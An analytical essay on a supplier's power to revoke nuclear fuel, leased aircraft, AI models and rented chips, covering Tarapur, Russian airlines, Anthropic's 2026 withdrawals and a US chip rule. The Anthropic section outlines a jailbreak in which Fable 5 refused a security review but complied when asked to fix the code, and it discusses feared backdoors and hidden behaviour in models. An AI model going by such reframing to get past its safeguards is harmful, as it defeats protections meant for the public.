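In April 1981 the Reagan administration told India that it intended to end the 1963 agreement, according to NZPA's *U.S. 'has cut Indian N-link'*, which cites the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*. In July 1982 it instead proposed that France take over the fuel deliveries and that the rest of the agreement stay in force. This allowed the United States to stop supplying fuel, as its law required, without giving India grounds to say that the agreement had collapsed.

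India had to negotiate terms again when France replaced the United States as supplier. France told India that it had no objection to reprocessing, which the United States had opposed for years, but it wanted safeguards to continue after 1993. India refused, and Rao told parliament that it would rather go without French fuel than accept this condition. France eventually agreed to supply Tarapur on the same terms as the United States, according to the Girilal Jain Archive's *Indo-French Ties*, an Indian newspaper editorial of the time. The first French fuel arrived in May 1983.

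France replaced the United States as India's fuel supplier at Washington's request, so it did not undercut an embargo as the Soviet Union might have. The effect on American leverage was similar, though, because India got its fuel without accepting full-scope safeguards or renouncing further explosions. The United States kept its claim to a veto over reprocessing, but India still disputed it, and the editorial *Making A Mess* (Girilal Jain Archive) criticized the settlement for leaving the question open.

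The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, an American legal brief from about 1984, argued that the United States could still suspend the fuel deliveries that France was making on its behalf, and urged the government to do so while there was still fuel to withhold. But the Tarapur station was still running on French uranium in 1993, when the 30-year agreement was about to expire. France then announced that it would stop supplying the station, and some Indian officials saw this as a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993).

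The United States eventually relaxed its condition. A December 2006 law allowed the president to exempt a nuclear cooperation agreement with India from several requirements of American export law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. President Bush sent such an agreement to Congress in September 2008, while CIRUS was still running.

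## Western aircraft leased to Russia in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian airlines were flying about 700 aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies (lessors). Under a lease, the lessor keeps legal title, while the airline pays rent, maintains the aircraft and returns it when the lease ends. The lessors therefore had a much clearer right to their aircraft than Canada had to the CIRUS reactor in India. Western governments required them to exercise that right by ending the leases, and also cut off spare parts and maintenance for the aircraft.

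### How the leases ended

On 25 February the European Union banned the supply of aircraft and aviation parts to Russia and gave lessors until 28 March to wind down existing leases. The United States had tightened its export controls the day before, and the United Kingdom followed on 1 March without a wind-down period. The EU said its ban would "degrade one of the key sectors of Russia's economy", since factories in the EU, the United States and Canada had built three quarters of Russia's commercial fleet.

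AerCap, an Irish company and the world's largest lessor, asked its Russian customers on 26 February to fly its aircraft to France, Spain or Ireland. All Irish lessors had terminated their Russian leases by the EU's deadline, according to Insurance Journal's *Irish Lessors Terminate All Russian Airline Leases* (2022).

*Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), a London High Court judgment in a dispute between lessors and their insurers, describes the Russian response almost day by day. On 4 March regional offices of Russia's aviation regulator told airlines to apply to put their leased aircraft on the Russian register. The next day the regulator advised airlines to stop flying abroad, where other countries might seize the aircraft. A ban on exporting aircraft took effect on 10 March.

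Bermuda, where many of the aircraft were registered, suspended their certificates of airworthiness on 12 March. An aircraft cannot fly lawfully without one, so this was the closest thing the suppliers' side had to an off switch. It worked for two days, until President Putin signed a law on 14 March that let the Russian regulator issue its own certificates. The government soon allowed airlines to register aircraft without the lessor's consent. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told a parliamentary committee that Western countries would not release aircraft sent there for servicing, because "we took someone else's property".

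Butcher accepted expert evidence that the aviation sanctions were unusual because they "presupposed that Russian entities would cooperate" in returning the aircraft. Some airlines were willing to cooperate. S7, the largest private airline, asked for permission to return some of its aircraft, and its founder later told a lessor that government pressure had included physical threats. UTair prepared its aircraft for departure and sought permission to fly them to Kazakhstan and Jordan, but never got it. The government of its home region then ordered the airline to keep flying them, regardless of anyone else's requests. The lessors could sometimes persuade their customers, but nothing they could offer or threaten would change the Russian government's position.

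### How many aircraft the lessors recovered

In March 2023 Savelyev said that lessors had demanded 595 aircraft and that Russia had lost 75, though a year earlier he had put the loss at 78. If all 75 were among the aircraft demanded, Russia lost about one in eight of them. Roughly a quarter of the 75 were already abroad for maintenance.

AerCap recovered 18 of the 28 aircraft it had leased to a group of airlines with Turkish links. Most of these aircraft were outside Russia when the invasion began. It also recovered a few aircraft that were abroad for maintenance or to be returned. The only aircraft it recovered without the airline's help was a jet that Turkey prevented from leaving.

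In early March 2022 the airline Azur offered to help AerCap recover an aircraft. It said it would fly the aircraft to Egypt, "pull some of the circuit plugs" and declare a technical fault, so that AerCap could apply to have the aircraft arrested. The plan worked, but Ireland's ambassador reported that Russia was pressing Egypt not to release the aircraft, and AerCap did not get it back until after a meeting with Egypt's aviation minister in October.

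Even a court order outside Russia might not be enough to recover an aircraft. On 2 June 2022 AerCap obtained an order in Sri Lanka for the arrest of an aircraft flown by Aeroflot, Russia's state-controlled flag carrier. Russia threatened to withdraw an oil and gas arrangement, Aeroflot announced that it would stop flying to Sri Lanka, and the authorities there released the aircraft four days later.

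Russia has since allowed a few aircraft to be returned. The airline S7 spent eight months getting permission to return two Boeing 737 MAX jets, a model that Russia did not allow to fly. In March 2024 the cargo airline AirBridgeCargo returned two Boeing 747s to a lessor with Chinese owners. The Russian government was apparently willing to give up aircraft that it could not use or whose owners came from a friendly country.

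### The insurance claims

Lessors who could not recover their aircraft claimed on their insurance. The 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines in the London case were insured for more than $4.5 billion, according to the High Court's summary of *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). Each lessor had one policy or section covering war risks, including seizure by a government, and another covering most other causes of loss. The two groups of insurers therefore argued over whether the airlines had kept the aircraft for commercial reasons or because the Russian government had ordered them to.

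Butcher ruled in June 2025 that the Russian government's export ban caused the loss, which made the war-risk insurers liable. The judgment dates the loss to 10 March 2022, when the ban took effect. The lessors still held title then, but for insurance purposes an owner loses an aircraft once the owner is unlikely ever to recover it.

AerCap owned 116 of the aircraft. In 2023 it received $1.3 billion through settlements with Russian airlines and a Russian insurer, and it put its remaining loss at $2.05 billion. Its war-risk cover was capped at $1.2 billion, and the court awarded it about $1 billion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap's $1 billion award in insurance case* (2025). The settlements and the award together cover roughly two thirds of AerCap's total loss. Some of the Russian settlements also transferred title to the aircraft, so the lessors gave up the legal ownership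 they had hoped would get the aircraft back.

The insurers have had trouble passing on the cost. Chubb and Fidelis, which had paid AerCap, lost a case in May 2026 to recover about $340 million (Corry, 2026, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*). In another London trial, the reinsurers behind policies arranged by the Russian airlines argue that Russian law prevents lessors from claiming on them directly, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*. Much of the immediate cost of ending the leases has therefore fallen on Western lessors and insurers.

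### Flying without the manufacturers' support

The EU's ban also covered spare parts, maintenance and technical assistance, all of which an airliner needs. Some parts have a fixed life, engines need periodic overhauls in specialised workshops, and manufacturers revise their manuals and software as they learn about faults. Without this support, an aircraft can still fly until something fails or the airline decides it is no longer safe, much as an AI chip would run for the rest of its service life.

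Some people in the industry expected the leased aircraft to become unusable quickly. On 5 March 2022 Ural Airlines told a lessor that it could service its Airbus neo jets, a recent model with new engines, for no more than two months. Ural was asking the government to let it return these aircraft, so it had a reason to be pessimistic. Flight data presented to the High Court showed that neos at Ural, S7 and two other airlines were still in regular use in January 2023. In September 2022 President Putin wondered aloud whether Russia could fly the leased aircraft for "one year, two, three".

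A government plan from June 2022 was more accurate, forecasting that at least 70 per cent of the foreign fleet would remain in operation until the end of 2025. In June 2025 most of the aircraft in the London case were still in Russia and carrying passengers, according to 4 Pump Court (2025), a set of barristers' chambers. However, AirBridgeCargo, its sister airline Atran, and Red Wings had stopped flying their leased aircraft in March 2022. The first two were cargo airlines and could not easily switch from international to domestic routes.

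Russian airlines have kept operating partly by buying parts through intermediaries in third countries and by stripping grounded aircraft. One grounded jet can supply several others, so the fleet shrinks gradually rather than stopping all at once, but the stock of parts is limited. *Wings Still Clipped?* (Salisbury, 2025) examines how Russia's air force and parts of its civil aviation adapted to the embargo. Russia had persistent trouble obtaining electronics and machine tools, and there were signs of fatigue, but it kept its aircraft flying.

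### The decline by 2026

In the summer of 2026, 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines were out of service, according to figures from the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* cited in HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené, kvôli sankciám im chýbajú* (2026). These airlines carry more than 90 per cent of the country's passengers. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) describes a similar share, nearly a fifth, as double the normal rate, so about 65 of the 130 aircraft would probably have been out of service anyway.

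These figures cover the airlines' whole fleets, including aircraft built in Russia, so they do not show what share of the leased aircraft survived. They may also understate the decline if airlines have removed aircraft stripped for parts from their fleets.

The share of aircraft out of service varies widely between airlines. Excluding the Aeroflot Group, which has kept most of its fleet flying, it rises to nearly 30 per cent, according to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026). At S7 it was about 32 per cent, largely because of engine problems on its Airbus jets. Airlines elsewhere have also had to ground Airbus neo jets because of engine defects, but they can send the engines to the manufacturers' workshops for repair.

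S7 and Ural had expected this. In March 2022 both wanted to return their neos first, and S7 hoped to exchange them for the older version. Ural correctly predicted which aircraft would be hardest to maintain, but its two-month estimate was far too short.

Passenger numbers are a poorer guide to the effect of the sanctions. Russian airlines carried 111 million people in 2021 and 95 million in 2022, a fall of 14 per cent. Savelyev said that the airlines had lost 19 million passengers because of closed airports, which would account for the whole fall. Russia had also lost many of its international routes, which reduced the need for aircraft.

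The decline in safety is even harder to estimate. An airline can keep more aircraft flying by stretching its maintenance intervals instead of grounding aircraft it cannot maintain properly, but this increases the risk to passengers. So Aeroflot's good figures could reflect better access to parts, a greater tolerance of risk, or both. Fatal airline accidents are also so rare that a few years of data from one country would not reveal a moderate increase in danger.

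Ukrainian military intelligence claimed in July 2026 that much of Russia's fleet of Western aircraft had outlived its guaranteed service life, according to UNN's *В рф значительная часть западного авиапарка исчерпала гарантированный ресурс* (2026). Ukraine has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible for aircraft that have gone four years without the manufacturers' support. It does not show how many of them are unsafe.

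### What Russia paid to keep them

Withdrawing support made the aircraft more expensive to keep, so the Russian government gave the aviation industry 174 billion roubles in 2022, which Savelyev called the largest such aid in the history of aviation. Under the main programme, an airline received 1.11 roubles for each kilometre it flew a passenger if it kept at least 72 per cent of the previous year's traffic. The leading airlines ended 2022 with record profits. By March 2023 the government had also set aside about 300 billion roubles to buy aircraft from their foreign owners.

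Russia is finding it harder to replace the aircraft than to keep them. According to the 2022 plan, Russian factories could not quickly replace the foreign jets that airlines would retire. Euronews' *Russia plans ticket fee to bankroll struggling aircraft industry* (2026) describes a proposal to charge passengers 500 roubles on domestic flights and 1,000 on international ones from 2027, to help pay for leasing and operating 258 Russian-built aircraft.

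Meanwhile, Russia has asked Vietnam to lend it aircraft with crews and maintenance. Euronews notes that these would have to be Airbus or Boeing jets, and that the Vietnamese airlines supplying them could face sanctions themselves.

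## Two withdrawals of Claude in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, shut down its two newest models for every user in the world within hours. It could do this because the models ran on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. The companies that leased aircraft to Russia had no such control and could not stop the planes from flying, even though they still owned them. Anthropic also could not have switched off the Claude models that the Pentagon ran inside classified networks during their dispute earlier that year.

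In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off customers the company wanted to keep, and in the earlier dispute the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, so neither case was a simple revocation by a supplier. But both involved the same company and similar models, so they show fairly clearly how much the ability to revoke access depends on who runs the servers.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

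At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter gave no reasons, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, but not American users.

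Anthropic cut off Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An online service may know a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, but none of these reveals citizenship. Many customers are companies whose employees share an account. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the market research firm Forrester, points out that Anthropic would have needed citizenship details for all these people. It would also have had to make sure that the partners who host or resell its models applied the same rule. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

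The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

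In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This somewhat resembles the snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal, but without the 30-day wait.

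### Is remote use of a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can use such a letter to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This letter covered every foreigner, rather than particular buyers as those had. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

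The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

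Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. But customers only sent text to Fable 5 and received text back, and the weights stayed on the servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought existing law did not cover it. The same question arises for rented chips, the subject of a US rule of November 2026.

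Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis plausible but distinguishes sharply between controls on a model's weights, on its outputs and on all use of it. The law covers weights most clearly, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem. The law's definition of "technology" might also cover some outputs, such as information that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. This would justify blocking those outputs, but a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block them.

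The courts had not settled the question when the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order, and the case was still pending on 30 June. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had also asked Lutnick for the order's legal basis and the criteria for lifting it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### The jailbreak behind the order

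The dispute over Anthropic's safeguards began with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. According to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, cited by Forrester, Fable 5 would not review a piece of code for security issues but complied when asked to fix the code. The process took several steps and a lot of manual work.

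David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. He also wrote that the administration hoped Fable 5 would return to general release as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026).

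Anthropic regarded the jailbreak as minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had found a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. When the company later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

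These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were unremarkable, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have obtained by developing the technique further. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the advanced cyber capabilities that distinguish Mythos 5. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but without its details it is hard to say whether officials had found something worse.

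To fix the problem, Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers while the main model is running. According to the company, it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Because Anthropic controls the service, it could apply this change to every Fable 5 user at once. A supplier of hosted access can therefore restrict one dangerous use without withdrawing the whole model.

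### What users lost and kept

Users lost the two models that evening but kept the answers and code they had already received. These outputs could be valuable to the partners in Project Glasswing. InfoQ reported in June that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Earlier versions must have found most of them, since Mythos 5 was three days old when the order arrived. An organisation with such a list can keep repairing its software after losing the model, but it cannot use the list to examine new software. This kind of residual capability therefore runs out, unlike a copy of the weights.

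Most customers also still had Anthropic's older models, so they lost only the improvement that Fable 5 offered. Forrester thought the damage to businesses was probably small because few had built the new model into their products yet. It would have been greater after a year. Models behave differently, so a company that switches models has to redesign and retest the software it built around the old one.

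People who defend computer systems had more to lose. On 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The shutdown also weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). These users had no part in the dispute, which was about whether somebody else might misuse the model. Nor did the American customers who lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

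The shutdown gave customers a reason to depend less on hosted American models, but there is little evidence that many did so in June. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Forrester advised companies to explore running models locally and to line up backup suppliers in other regions. It also warned against simply replacing an American model with a European or Chinese one, which would expose the customer to another government's controls. These recommendations and statements of intent don't show that customers moved. Few probably had enough reason to, because the outage lasted less than three weeks and older models were still available.

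A better-documented switch resulted from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. An Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration. But the partner was reacting to a government ban on Claude, and switching suppliers would not necessarily have made it more independent.

### The Pentagon breaks with Anthropic

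At the time of the break, Anthropic's models had been on the US government's classified networks since June 2024, according to the company. From March 2025 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The department's uses included intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal*.

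A federal court in San Francisco set out the history of the dispute in an *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

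On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that already relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told all military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for this instruction to contractors.

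### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The Pentagon justified the designation in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He also raised the possibility of hidden backdoors and gradual "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. The most powerful military in the world had fears similar to those a poorer country might have about depending on a foreign supplier's AI.

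The San Francisco court found that Anthropic could not have done this to a model that the Pentagon was already running. The company provides the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and then has no access to it. It cannot alter the model, shut it down or read what users type. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. In its appeal in Washington, Anthropic also said that it had no "kill switch" (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic*).

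Much of the technical evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector, who was not a neutral witness. But the Pentagon and its contractors had the systems and a strong reason to look for a backdoor. The government did not rebut the evidence, and it dropped its claim that Anthropic had such access.

For the same reasons, Anthropic could not enforce the two restrictions that had caused the dispute. The court described them as purely contractual, since the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If a military unit had used the model for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned about it only from the press or from someone involved. It could then have gone to court or withheld future models, but Claude would have kept running in the meantime.

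| | Fable 5, public service | Claude Gov, Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Anthropic and its cloud partners | The Pentagon, its contractors and their cloud providers |
| What Anthropic can see | Customer data, which it keeps for 30 days | Neither prompts nor risk scores |
| How it changes | Anthropic can add safeguards for everyone at once | Anthropic supplies a new model, which others test first |
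| How Anthropic can enforce its terms | By blocking requests or closing accounts | Through the contract, or by withholding new models |
| Time needed to remove it | Hours | 180 days planned |

The government had a better argument about future versions. It said in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it. This is possible in principle, though the court noted that many other suppliers of defence software could do the same. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement model rather than patch the old one like an ordinary program, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model before approving it. These tests would probably catch a model that refused routine military tasks, but they might miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, so the customer still has to trust its supplier to some extent.

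New models also give the supplier most of its remaining leverage, because the customer's copy becomes outdated. The US government still wanted Anthropic's new models after banning the company. In April 2026, according to press reports cited by the court, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying an earlier version of Mythos. But a threat to withhold the next model would do little to stop a customer satisfied with the one it already had.

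To take Claude away from a customer like the Pentagon, a government would have to order whoever runs the servers to stop the model. A commercial cloud provider that runs them might be able to do this even though Anthropic cannot. If the customer owns and operates the servers itself, the government has no outside company to order.

### A slower phase-out

Civilian agencies could drop Claude quickly. On 27 February, the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration said it was suspending Anthropic's models on the AI platform it runs for other agencies. The government's personnel office blocked its staff's access the same day. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools.

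The Pentagon gave itself longer, telling its departments in a memorandum of 5 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. ASIS International had reported in February that removal would probably take at least three months. Tom's Hardware, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran in the meantime, including to identify targets. The Pentagon had called Anthropic a threat, but it was apparently willing to rely on Claude in combat at least until it had a replacement.

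Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 26 March, the San Francisco court suspended the designation made under a 2010 military procurement law. The judge said the Pentagon could still lawfully change suppliers. The federal appeals court in Washington left a parallel designation under a 2018 law in place while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

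By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*). On 11 September, after the 180 days had passed, the department was still moving its classified work off Claude and expected to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The checks that a new supplier must pass probably explain part of the delay. Anthropic had needed 18 months to get clearance for classified projects, although some of its rivals already had Pentagon contracts.

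The break also affected companies that had no part in the dispute. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members were losing contracts and might have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Some did not know whether the ban covered products they had made with Claude's help. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but the court's suspension in March limited the immediate damage.

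On 27 August the San Francisco court ruled that the designation under the 2010 law was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A week later a senior Pentagon official said the ban still stood, despite comments by Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

The Washington appeals court then upheld the designation under the 2018 law on 25 September, by two votes to one. It held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering another appeal (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude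 out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

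## Rented chips: the US remote-access rule of November 2026

Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 within hours, and people who want the United States to rent AI chips to China instead of selling them hope for similar control over computing power. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued for renting just after President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from selling China the H20, a chip tailored to that market. The seller of a chip doesn't know who will use it or for what, but a cloud provider that rents one out keeps possession of it, can check who its customers are, and can stop the service "at any stage". Renting also gives more frequent chances to bargain, because contracts come up for renewal more often than the three or four years it takes customers to replace chips they own.

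This argument depends on an American company such as Amazon or Microsoft running the data centre. Chinese developers mostly rented instead from operators in Southeast Asia and Japan that had bought Nvidia chips, and the US government could not close those accounts itself. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 therefore puts pressure on the operators, who need American permission to get more chips.

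### What Chinese developers rented

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes two of the larger known cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

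Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to refine a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Whether they are too few to train one depends on the model. A B200 performs about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If INF Tech's chips were B200s, they could have performed the 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about nine days at full speed, or perhaps three weeks at the speeds real training runs reach. The largest American models need much more computing power, but a start-up could still have trained a very capable model on the chips it rented.

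The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad make up 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026 and could make up 32 per cent in 2027. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites these figures and adds that about two thirds of the overseas demand goes to Southeast Asia. Tan says much of this capacity is on contracts of five to seven years. Owners replace their chips after three or four years, before such contracts end, so the supplier has fewer chances to bargain at renewal than RAND's argument suggests.

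These rentals were legal under BIS's earlier advisory opinions on cloud computing, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. In August 2026, BIS began to map the rentals after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026).

Congress had been trying to restrict the practice since at least 2024, when the House of Representatives passed a first Remote Access Security Act that stalled in the Senate. The version the House passed in January 2026, sponsored by the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would let BIS require licences for cloud services, including those from data centres inside the United States. The Senate had still not passed the bill when BIS issued its own rule in November, and lawmakers were trying to add other export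 controls to the annual defence bill (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*).

BIS could already restrict foreign data centres without the bill. As Tan explained in May, it could attach conditions to exports of the chips inside them, but had chosen not to. The Treasury and the National Security Council eventually wrote the rule for BIS, during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

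### How the rule works

The main requirement of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a licence for sending advanced chips to certain data centres. A supplier needs one if it knows that the data centre, wherever it is, will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials decide applications case by case.

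The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the transactions are reported monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

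"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is about 760 H100s. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the threshold is about 330 B200s. INF Tech rented roughly seven times that number and Tencent 45 times. Garcia Herrero says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

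The threshold still allows a Chinese company to train a model on the scale of the best Chinese models of early 2025, but probably not one that competes with the current leaders. At full speed, 760 H100s could perform the 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about two months, though in practice they might take five. A training run 25 times larger would take more than four years even at full speed.

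A company could try to get around the threshold by renting slightly less than this amount at each of several data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to the total across "linked" data centres, which are networked to share resources and balance their workloads. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, so connecting distant sites for training might make them count as linked. Running a finished model is easier to divide among sites, since each can answer different users.

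Specialists who advised the project behind *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) warned that if a developer could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. Many more ordinary customers would then be subject to checks.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see on shopping sites and social media. But the chips that run these systems can also train language models. To use the exemption, an operator has to know both who its customer is and what the customer is doing, but cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work.

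### Chips already in place

BIS also extended the rule to chips that an operator already has. If a data centre bought them for other customers and later starts providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence for that change, even if it took no part in the original export. The chip therefore remains legally subject to an American condition after its sale, although the United States has no way to switch the chip off to enforce it.

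Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that wants to keep expanding with Nvidia chips, but a data centre can run the chips it already has for years without another delivery. Withholding fuel was a stronger threat to the Tarapur power station because its reactors used up their fuel.

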